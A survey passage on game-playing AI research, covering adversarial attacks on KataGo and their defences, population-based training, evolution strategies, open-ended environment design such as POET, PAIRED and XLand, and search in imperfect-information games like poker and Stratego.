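Changing a game puts an agent in situations it wasn't trained on. The failures of AlphaZero-style agents in Nim showed that self-play can also leave weaknesses even when the game stays the same. The open-source Go program KataGo had such a weakness, although it played far better than any human professional.

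Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, the adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger versions, and then KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

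The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

The new adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluates captures. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often only one move before, when it can no longer save the stones.

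This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations in its tree search) per move, which is more search than it needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary wins because it has found one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, not because it is better at Go.

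People can use the same trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional the win. Other people used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two other programs. Someone who knows the trick doesn't need access to KataGo's network, which the adversary needed during training.

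### Defences that new adversaries defeated

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

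Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In iterated training, an adversary and a defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. One explanation for the weakness was that a convolutional network judges groups from local patterns and loses track of large rings. The table gives the success of adversaries trained against each defended program:

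| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of the ring. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 program. The program repeatedly gave away two stones in a position where the rules then forbade it to recapture. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

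More search and extra training made the attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 search visits. Against the program produced by iterated training, an adversary with a new attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. During iterated training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

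These results suggest that the convolutional network is not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, because an agent that plays only opponents that evaluate positions as it does rarely has to handle positions they all misjudge. However, the transformer was weaker than KataGo, and a larger one might behave differently.

*ResTNet* (2024) describes another defence, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It greatly reduced the success rate of the original ring attack, which had averaged about 70%. But KataGo's own defence had also stopped the original adversary, and a retrained one then beat it, so resisting a known attack is weak evidence of safety against new ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies,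 as AlphaStar's league did, but they did not test this on Go.

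## Populations, evolution and generated worlds, from 2017

Researchers have used populations of agents to supply varied opponents, tune an agent's settings, train networks without ordinary gradients and discover new learning rules. Related work varies the world as well as the agents, repeatedly giving them new levels or tasks so that they can't succeed by memorising one game.

### Population-based training

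A learning rate that suits the start of training may be too high later on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained dozens of agents at once and changed their settings along the way. With 40 agents, one cycle works like this:

1. Each agent trains separately, with its own settings, for between one and ten million steps.
2. The program ranks the agents by their rewards in the last ten episodes.
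3. Each agent in the bottom 20% (the worst eight) copies the weights and settings of a random agent in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, so a learning rate of 0.0010 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. Training then continues from the copied weights.

No agent starts from scratch again, so the whole process takes about as long as a single run, although it needs 40 times the computation. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with training the same number of agents on random, fixed settings. The best agent's average rose from 93% to 106% of human level on 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks.

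Training with the population's final settings from the start worked less well, so part of the gain came from changing the settings during training. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results. The method always copies the current best performers, so a small population can quickly lose its variety.

### Capture the Flag

The same method can tune an agent's rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and their game points, and every match took place on a newly generated map.

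An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, so each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on these rewards, while population-based training adjusted their sizes according to how often the agent won. By contrast, OpenAI Five's designers set its reward sizes by hand.

In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Even after practising for 12 hours against one fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games and drew 6.3%.

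The agents had some physical advantages. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 ms, compared with 559 ms for people, and 80% of their tagging shots hit, compared with 48% for people. People saw more detail and were better at long range. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did.

### Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

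Population-based training still relies on reinforcement learning to update each network. Evolution strategies do without it. They make random changes to a network's weights, let each altered network play, and move the weights towards the changes that earned higher returns. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this estimate of the gradient:

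∇J(θ) ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, σ sets the size of the changes, F is the return from a complete episode and *n* is the number of altered networks. Suppose a network has one weight, θ = 2, and σ is 0.1. If the return is 12 at θ = 2.1 (ε = 1) and 10 at θ = 1.9 (ε = −1), the estimate is (12 − 10) / (2 × 0.1) = 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.1.

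The method needs no value function, discount factor or backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a network's gradient. It is also unusually easy to run across many computers. If each machine can reproduce the others' random numbers, it needs to send only one number per episode, the return. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on 18 CPU cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440.

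The cost is more experience. On the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, evolution strategies needed seven to eight times as many steps as TRPO to reach the same final performance, although they needed fewer on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On Atari, they trained on 1 billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million, with about the same amount of network computation. Evolution strategies did better in 23 games and worse in 28, and some of the differences were enormous:

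| Game | Evolution strategies | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 13,752 |
| Star Gunner | 1,470 | 64,393 |

Each action adds noise to a policy-gradient estimate, so the estimate is less reliable over long episodes unless a critic or a discount factor reduces the noise. Evolution strategies avoid this because they change the weights only once per episode. But they ignore when each reward arrived, which is useful information in a game like Breakout, where a good move soon earns points.

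A genetic algorithm is simpler still. It keeps the best networks, makes randomly altered copies of them and repeats, without estimating a gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) reported good results on Atari and humanoid walking with networks of over four million weights, a size at which many researchers would have expected random changes to fail. It also combined the method with novelty search, which selects networks for behaving differently rather than scoring highly. The combination solved a task with misleading rewards on which reward-maximising methods failed.

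### DiscoRL: a learning rule found by machine

Evolution can also search for learning algorithms. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a population of about 300 candidate loss functions, including DQN's. Good new functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 random changes, or about three days of training on simple tasks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a learning rule on toy problems, and it worked moderately well on Atari games that were not used in its training.

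DiscoRL greatly expanded this approach. It uses a second network in place of the target formula that a researcher writes by hand in Q-learning. This network takes a stretch of an agent's play as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and for several predictions with no predefined meaning. The researchers train a population of agents on these targets in many environments, and adjust the second network so that the agents earn higher returns. They can then use the finished network as the learning rule for new agents that start from random weights.

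Disco57, a rule that DiscoRL discovered on 57 Atari games, had an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those same games, or nearly 14 times the human reference, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). That beat earlier rules designed by people. The rule also worked on the unfamiliar benchmarks Procgen, Crafter and NetHack, which is better evidence that it is generally useful. Disco103, discovered on a wider range of environments, did better still.

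In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues examined what the unspecified predictions had come to represent. Some indicated that large rewards were coming, and others how random the agent's policy would soon become. The rule therefore led the agent to predict useful quantities besides the expected return, though people still chose the form of the network and the environments in which the rule was learned.

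### Unseen levels and hide-and-seek

The wider the range of environments, the harder it is for an agent to succeed by memorising them. Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019, tests for such memorisation. A program generates the levels of each game, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues, who built Procgen, found that agents often needed thousands of training levels, and in some games as many as 10,000, before they did about as well on new levels as on the training ones. The new levels still came from the same generator. Researchers later moved the coin in CoinRun, one of the games, and found that agents had learned the wrong goal.

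Opponents that are also learning become harder as an agent improves, while random levels do not. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team received a reward for touching objects.

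The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers next discovered a quirk of the simulator that let them move a box while standing on it, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. Each new strategy was a response to the other team's previous one, while the objects and physics stayed the same.

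### POET: courses that evolve with their walkers

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, changes the physical world as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, paired each of up to 20 obstacle courses with a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. The first course is flat. POET then repeats three operations:

- It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers can already reach the end, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if an existing walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are far too hard or too easy, and it prefers courses unlike those it has already seen.
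- It trains each walker on its own course with evolution strategies.
- It tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces any walker that does worse than a visitor.

The third operation can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move forward on its knees. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. After the copy returned to the flat course and trained further, it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

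Evolution strategies alone could not solve the courses POET had produced. On three of them, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and passing required 230. The walkers learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on a sequence of steadily harder courses worked for some easier targets but not for the hardest ones.

This comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, so it could not fail on any of them. They also gave the competing sequence as much training as POET had spent on the target's direct ancestors, which leaves out the training POET spent on all the other courses. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 CPU cores. The evidence is strong that POET can reach skills that direct training misses, but weaker that it would be the better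 choice for a course chosen in advance.

### Regret and PAIRED's three players

POET identifies suitable courses using fixed score limits, which a researcher has to choose for each kind of task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a more general rule. In unsupervised environment design, researchers specify what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program chooses the training environments. Random choices rarely produce a real maze. A program designed to minimize the agent's return puts the goal where no agent can reach it.

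Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing environments with high regret:

regret = best possible return in the environment − return of the agent's policy

Regret is high only in mazes where the agent could do much better than it does. It is zero in an impossible maze, because even the best policy earns nothing there, and in a maze the agent has already mastered.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible return in a new maze without first solving it. Their method, PAIRED, therefore estimates it with a second agent. An adversary builds the maze, the protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison. The estimate is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. Some invented returns illustrate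 how it works:

| Maze | Best possible | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved only by the antagonist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solvable, but not yet by either | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

If agents earn more for reaching the goal sooner, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy minimizes worst-case regret if no player can do better by changing its policy alone, and the adversary and antagonist cannot do better by changing theirs together. Training may never reach such a point.

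PAIRED agents solved test mazes much more often than agents trained in two other ways, but they still failed in most trials. In a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their return and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents never did.

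The last row of the table shows PAIRED's main weakness. It estimates no regret for a solvable maze if the protagonist and antagonist both fail to solve it. Training three learners against each other is also unstable. Prioritised level replay uses neither an antagonist nor a learned adversary. It generates levels at random, estimates regret from signals such as the critic's errors, and replays the levels with the highest estimates. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes changes, including a larger reward for varied choices, that made PAIRED perform about as well as prioritised level replay.

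Easily computed estimates of regret can also be misleading. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford and colleagues found that common ones tracked how often the agent succeeded more closely than they tracked regret. They proposed scoring a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% and 0.25, its maximum, at 50%. It is simple and needs no second agent, but it requires a clear definition of success. A level decided by a coin toss would also get the maximum score, even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

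Tsai and colleagues' regret-guided AlphaZero (2026) instead compares the agent's evaluations with the final result. This suits board games, where a large gap usually means the agent misjudged a position or played it badly. In a game with dice, bad luck would produce a large gap too.

### XLand

Mazes and obstacle courses pose only one kind of problem. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which the landscape, the other players and the goal can all change. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or seeing an opponent who can't see you. About 200 such relations give more than 10³⁷ two-player games, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag. The agent receives a description of its goal and sees the world from its own position.

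Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to be useful, so before training on a task, the system runs the agent on it ten times and a random policy ten times. It accepts the task if the agent usually beats the random policy but seldom scores highly. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Without selected tasks and an extra reward scheme that encouraged early exploration, agents learned no meaningful policy.

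The final agent had trained on none of the test tasks, but it earned some reward in 95% of them, including every one that people could solve. This is a low bar, because satisfying the goal for just one of a task's 900 steps counts. Stooke and colleagues describe much of the behaviour as general heuristics, such as moving objects around until a reward state appears, rather than the best strategy for any one task.

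### The Adaptive Agent

The first XLand agent had to do well on its first attempt. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent, AdA, to improve over several attempts. They added hidden rules to XLand, bringing the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has to discover such rules by experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

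AdA plays each task for several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the agent for using what it remembers. During testing, its weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from memory alone. This is a form of meta-learning, in which slow training produces an agent that can learn quickly.

On new tasks, AdA typically tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently. It improved with extra trials on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in this way, while a transformer, which can look back at many earlier moments directly, did best. For choosing training tasks, prioritised level replay worked better than a simpler filter like that of the first XLand agent, and both clearly beat random selection.

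Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved over repeated trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially in the first few trials. The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts about as quickly as people, but it doesn't show that AdA plays better, because the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, while people brought knowledge from outside the game.

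One of the 30 tasks requires a player to use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. People could do this, but AdA could not. Showing AdA a human demonstration helped in some tasks but could not make up for experience missing from its training.

### Environments written by language models

A fixed list of objects and relations limits what an environment generator can produce, but a language model can write new objects and relations as code. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor and colleagues used a language model to generate a task and write code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. They then used a model to assess whether the task differed from earlier ones in an interesting way, and trained an agent on it with reinforcement learning. Tasks the agent had mastered became the starting point for new ones.

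This replaces a numerical measure of novelty with a judgement learned from human writing, which may better exclude trivial variations. It also adds new sources of error, because the program may contain a bug or reward something other than the described task. The project's longest demonstration, of up to 200 tasks, was run on the assumption that an agent would learn each one, so it is evidence that language models can keep inventing varied tasks, but not that agents can keep mastering them. Google DeepMind's later SIMA 2 agent also practised on tasks that a language model proposed.

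### How open-ended the results have been

An open-ended process would keep producing new kinds of problem, and agents able to solve them, for as long as it ran. None of these systems has done that. POET could vary only the roughness of the ground and the size or number of gaps, stumps and steps, all up to fixed limits. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original had not resolved the tension between inventing problems and solving them. The newer version could generate much more varied terrain, but its agents' only task was still to walk across it.

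XLand's tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, since most of its games recombine the same few relations. AdA's scores rose when the researchers enlarged its pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, but its failure with the simple tool suggests that more combinations of familiar parts will not teach an agent a skill it lacks. The gain from Disco57 to Disco103 also supports this, because the extra environments added new kinds of task as well as more of them.

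## Games with hidden information, from 2017

Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see, whereas chess and Go players see the whole position. AlphaZero's tree search fails in games of imperfect information because the value of a move depends on what the opponent believes. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played with much of the map hidden, but they used no look-ahead search. Researchers first developed a search method that worked for poker, where a player has few possible hands. They did not have one for Stratego, which has far more hidden information, until 2025.

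### Why a position has no single value

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 point, or 2 if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every action earns 0 on average against this strategy. Rock, for instance, loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 points from scissors 20% of the time.

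Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by searching one move ahead, as it would in chess, and looking up the value of the position after each action. All three values are 0, so the search gives no reason to prefer the right mixture of actions to playing rock every time. But an opponent who noticed that the program always played rock would always answer with paper, and rock would then be worth −1. Bluffing in poker also stops working if a player does it too often, a problem that doesn't arise with good moves in chess.

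Game theory evaluates whole strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives the best possible worst-case result. If the players take turns in each role, as in two-player poker, a player using an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent.

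A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. A strategy with low exploitability can still win less than is possible against a weak opponent. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each action a third of the time, only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

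### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium by playing itself and tracking regret, the difference between what an action would have earned and what the player actually earned. Suppose the player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper. Rock earned −1, paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching then sets the probability of each action to

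π(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺

where R⁺(a) is the action's total regret over all games so far, or 0 if that total is negative, and the sum covers all actions. The next mixture is therefore 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. The current mixture may keep swinging back and forth, but if both players follow the rule, the average of their mixtures approaches an equilibrium.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this rule to games with many decisions. It keeps separate regrets for each information state, which in poker means a player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program does not know the opponent's cards, so it averages each action's value over the hands the opponent might hold, weighting each hand by how likely the deal and the opponent's strategy are to lead there. These values are called counterfactual because they assume the player was trying to reach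 that situation. As Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues explain in *Student of Games* (2021), the guaranteed maximum distance between the average strategy and equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

In 2015, an improved form of CFR essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. That game has about 10¹³ decision points. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹, too many for a program to visit each one even once.

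### DeepStack and Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages with betting in between. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Earlier no-limit programs grouped similar hands and bet sizes together and solved the smaller game in advance, which left serious weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites tests in which a simple exploiting program could win more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of four such programs. A player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand.

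DeepStack stores no complete strategy. At every decision, it uses CFR to solve the part of the game just ahead. It has to keep this new solution consistent with its earlier play, so it carries two lists from one decision to the next:

- the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played;
- the return that the opponent could expect with each possible hand.

The new strategy must not let the opponent earn more than the second list allows. Otherwise, the opponent could profit by steering the game into that position.

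Beyond a few actions, a neural network replaces the rest of the search. It takes in the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and outputs a value for every hand. The researchers trained it on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. They proved that DeepStack's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the network's largest error, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. To decide within five seconds on one GPU, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the proof does not cover this shortcut.

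In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizeable margin. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount. The program designed to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's play also lost to DeepStack, although a better one might have found a weakness. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers built the rival program Libratus, pointed out that DeepStack had not faced top professionals.

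Libratus beat four leading poker specialists in January 2017, playing 120,000 hands over 20 days. According to HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017), it won 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about $1.8 million in chips. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but it faced stronger opponents.

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which used CFR before the match to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game. This game sorted the 2.4 billion possible final-round hands into 1.25 million groups. From the third betting round, Libratus solved a more detailed version of the rest of the game, limiting what the opponent could gain with each hand much as DeepStack did. If the opponent bet an unexpected amount, Libratus added that bet to the game and solved it again. It also used its opponents' bets during the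 match to decide which gaps in the blueprint to fill. Libratus stored its strategy in tables, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network agent.

Libratus sometimes bet many times the size of the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Noam Brown recalled that top players had associated such bets with bad play, and that the bets became much more popular after the match. The professionals lost even though they received a record of all of Libratus's hands at the end of each day.

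### Searching over beliefs: ReBeL and Student of Games

AlphaZero trains its network on positions from its own searches. DeepStack's network learned from random situations instead, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, combined search and self-play during training by changing what counts as a position.

In a hypothetical game, each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player really holds, and everyone can update their beliefs about that card. If the card is equally likely to be an ace or a king, and the player would always raise with an ace but only a quarter of the time with a king, a raise makes the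 ace 80% likely.

All players have the same information, so this is a game of perfect information, but it is strategically identical to the original. Its positions, called public belief states, consist of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, each of these positions has a single value. A value network for such a game must take both players' beliefs as input, because the public events alone do not determine a value (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

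ReBeL uses CFR to search a few moves ahead from a public belief state and its value network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The result becomes a training target for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of those later positions and repeats the process. In a simplified version of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained by self-play came close to equilibrium.

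In full two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the specialist Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 thousandths, with a standard deviation of 78. The difference is too uncertain to establish that ReBeL was better than Libratus, but ReBeL used much less poker knowledge.

Schmid and colleagues' Student of Games extended this approach to games with and without hidden information. Its search alternates between running CFR updates and adding promising positions to the tree. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden player around London. It won 55% of its Scotland Yard games against the best earlier program, which ran 10 million simulations per search, compared with 400 for Student of Games. In Go, it won only two of 400 games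 against AlphaZero.

Both programs need a probability for every possible set of private information. This is manageable in hold'em, where a player has 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, which is too many to list.

### DeepNash in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. Google DeepMind (2022) judged that tree search would not scale to this game. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues therefore relied on self-play without search for DeepNash, which they introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

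Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it did in StarCraft II. DeepNash counters this by changing the reward to penalize a player for moving away from a reference policy. When the policy converges, it becomes the new reference, and training repeats. In theory, this process leads towards a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked among its top three players of all time. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. Sokota and colleagues built a rival system, so they have an interest in the comparison, but DeepNash's later results at the 2023 Stratego World Championship support their criticism. It won 19 games and lost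 nine, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, brought search back. It has a policy–value network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Both start from random weights and learn by policy-gradient self-play.

The main innovation is to match the size of each update to the strength of regularisation, which for the move network is a penalty that pulls the policy towards random moves. This pull damps the circling only if the updates are small enough. Early in training, both the pull and the updates are strong, so the agent improves quickly, and both then shrink together. The agent's play remains too random if the pull weakens too slowly, but the agent becomes predictable and stops improving if it weakens too fast.

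A separate belief network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where their identities are known. It predicts one piece at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so Ataraxos can sample plausible arrangements without listing them all.

To choose a move, Ataraxos samples arrangements and tries each candidate move in them. It plays on for up to 40 moves with its network and averages the predicted results to get Q(a). It then makes one more policy update, for the current decision only. Leaving out a weak pull towards random play, the update is

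new π(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( Q(a) / c )

where *c* sets how closely the result stays to the network's policy. With c = 0.02, if two moves are equally likely and their values differ by 0.02, the better move rises from 50% to 73%. The table gives Elo ratings for variants of the search:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
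| Search without the pull towards the network's policy | 1,733 |

The last version is much worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that it overfits to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. The benefit of the learned beliefs is less certain because the 95% intervals for the second and third rows overlap slightly.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer had three weeks, earned extra money for wins and draws, and knew that the program would not adapt. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These are much stronger tests than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but still a limited search for weaknesses compared with the automated attacks on KataGo.

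Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 high-end GPUs, plus four days on four GPUs for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. A fast simulator accounts for part of the saving, but Ataraxos also needed only about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

Another kind of search succeeded in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* that their program Obscuro was significantly stronger than the world's best human player. Obscuro can search without considering every possibility consistent with the public information.

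### Plain self-play in Generals.io

An even simpler method worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid, seeing only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base, the "general". Each can make one move every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against the current version of itself, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaStar had needed human games and a league of agents, and OpenAI Five had also played against older versions of itself and used more detailed rewards.

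Random play rarely wins by capturing a distant general, so the researchers began training with the generals two to six squares apart and increased the distance as the agent learned to beat a random player. For the final agent, they averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds, which made it stronger than the latest version alone. They also trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest positive or negative advantages, a technique Ataraxos had used, which allowed twice as many training rounds in the same time.

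The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first score is overwhelming evidence that the agent was the stronger player, but the second is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.032).

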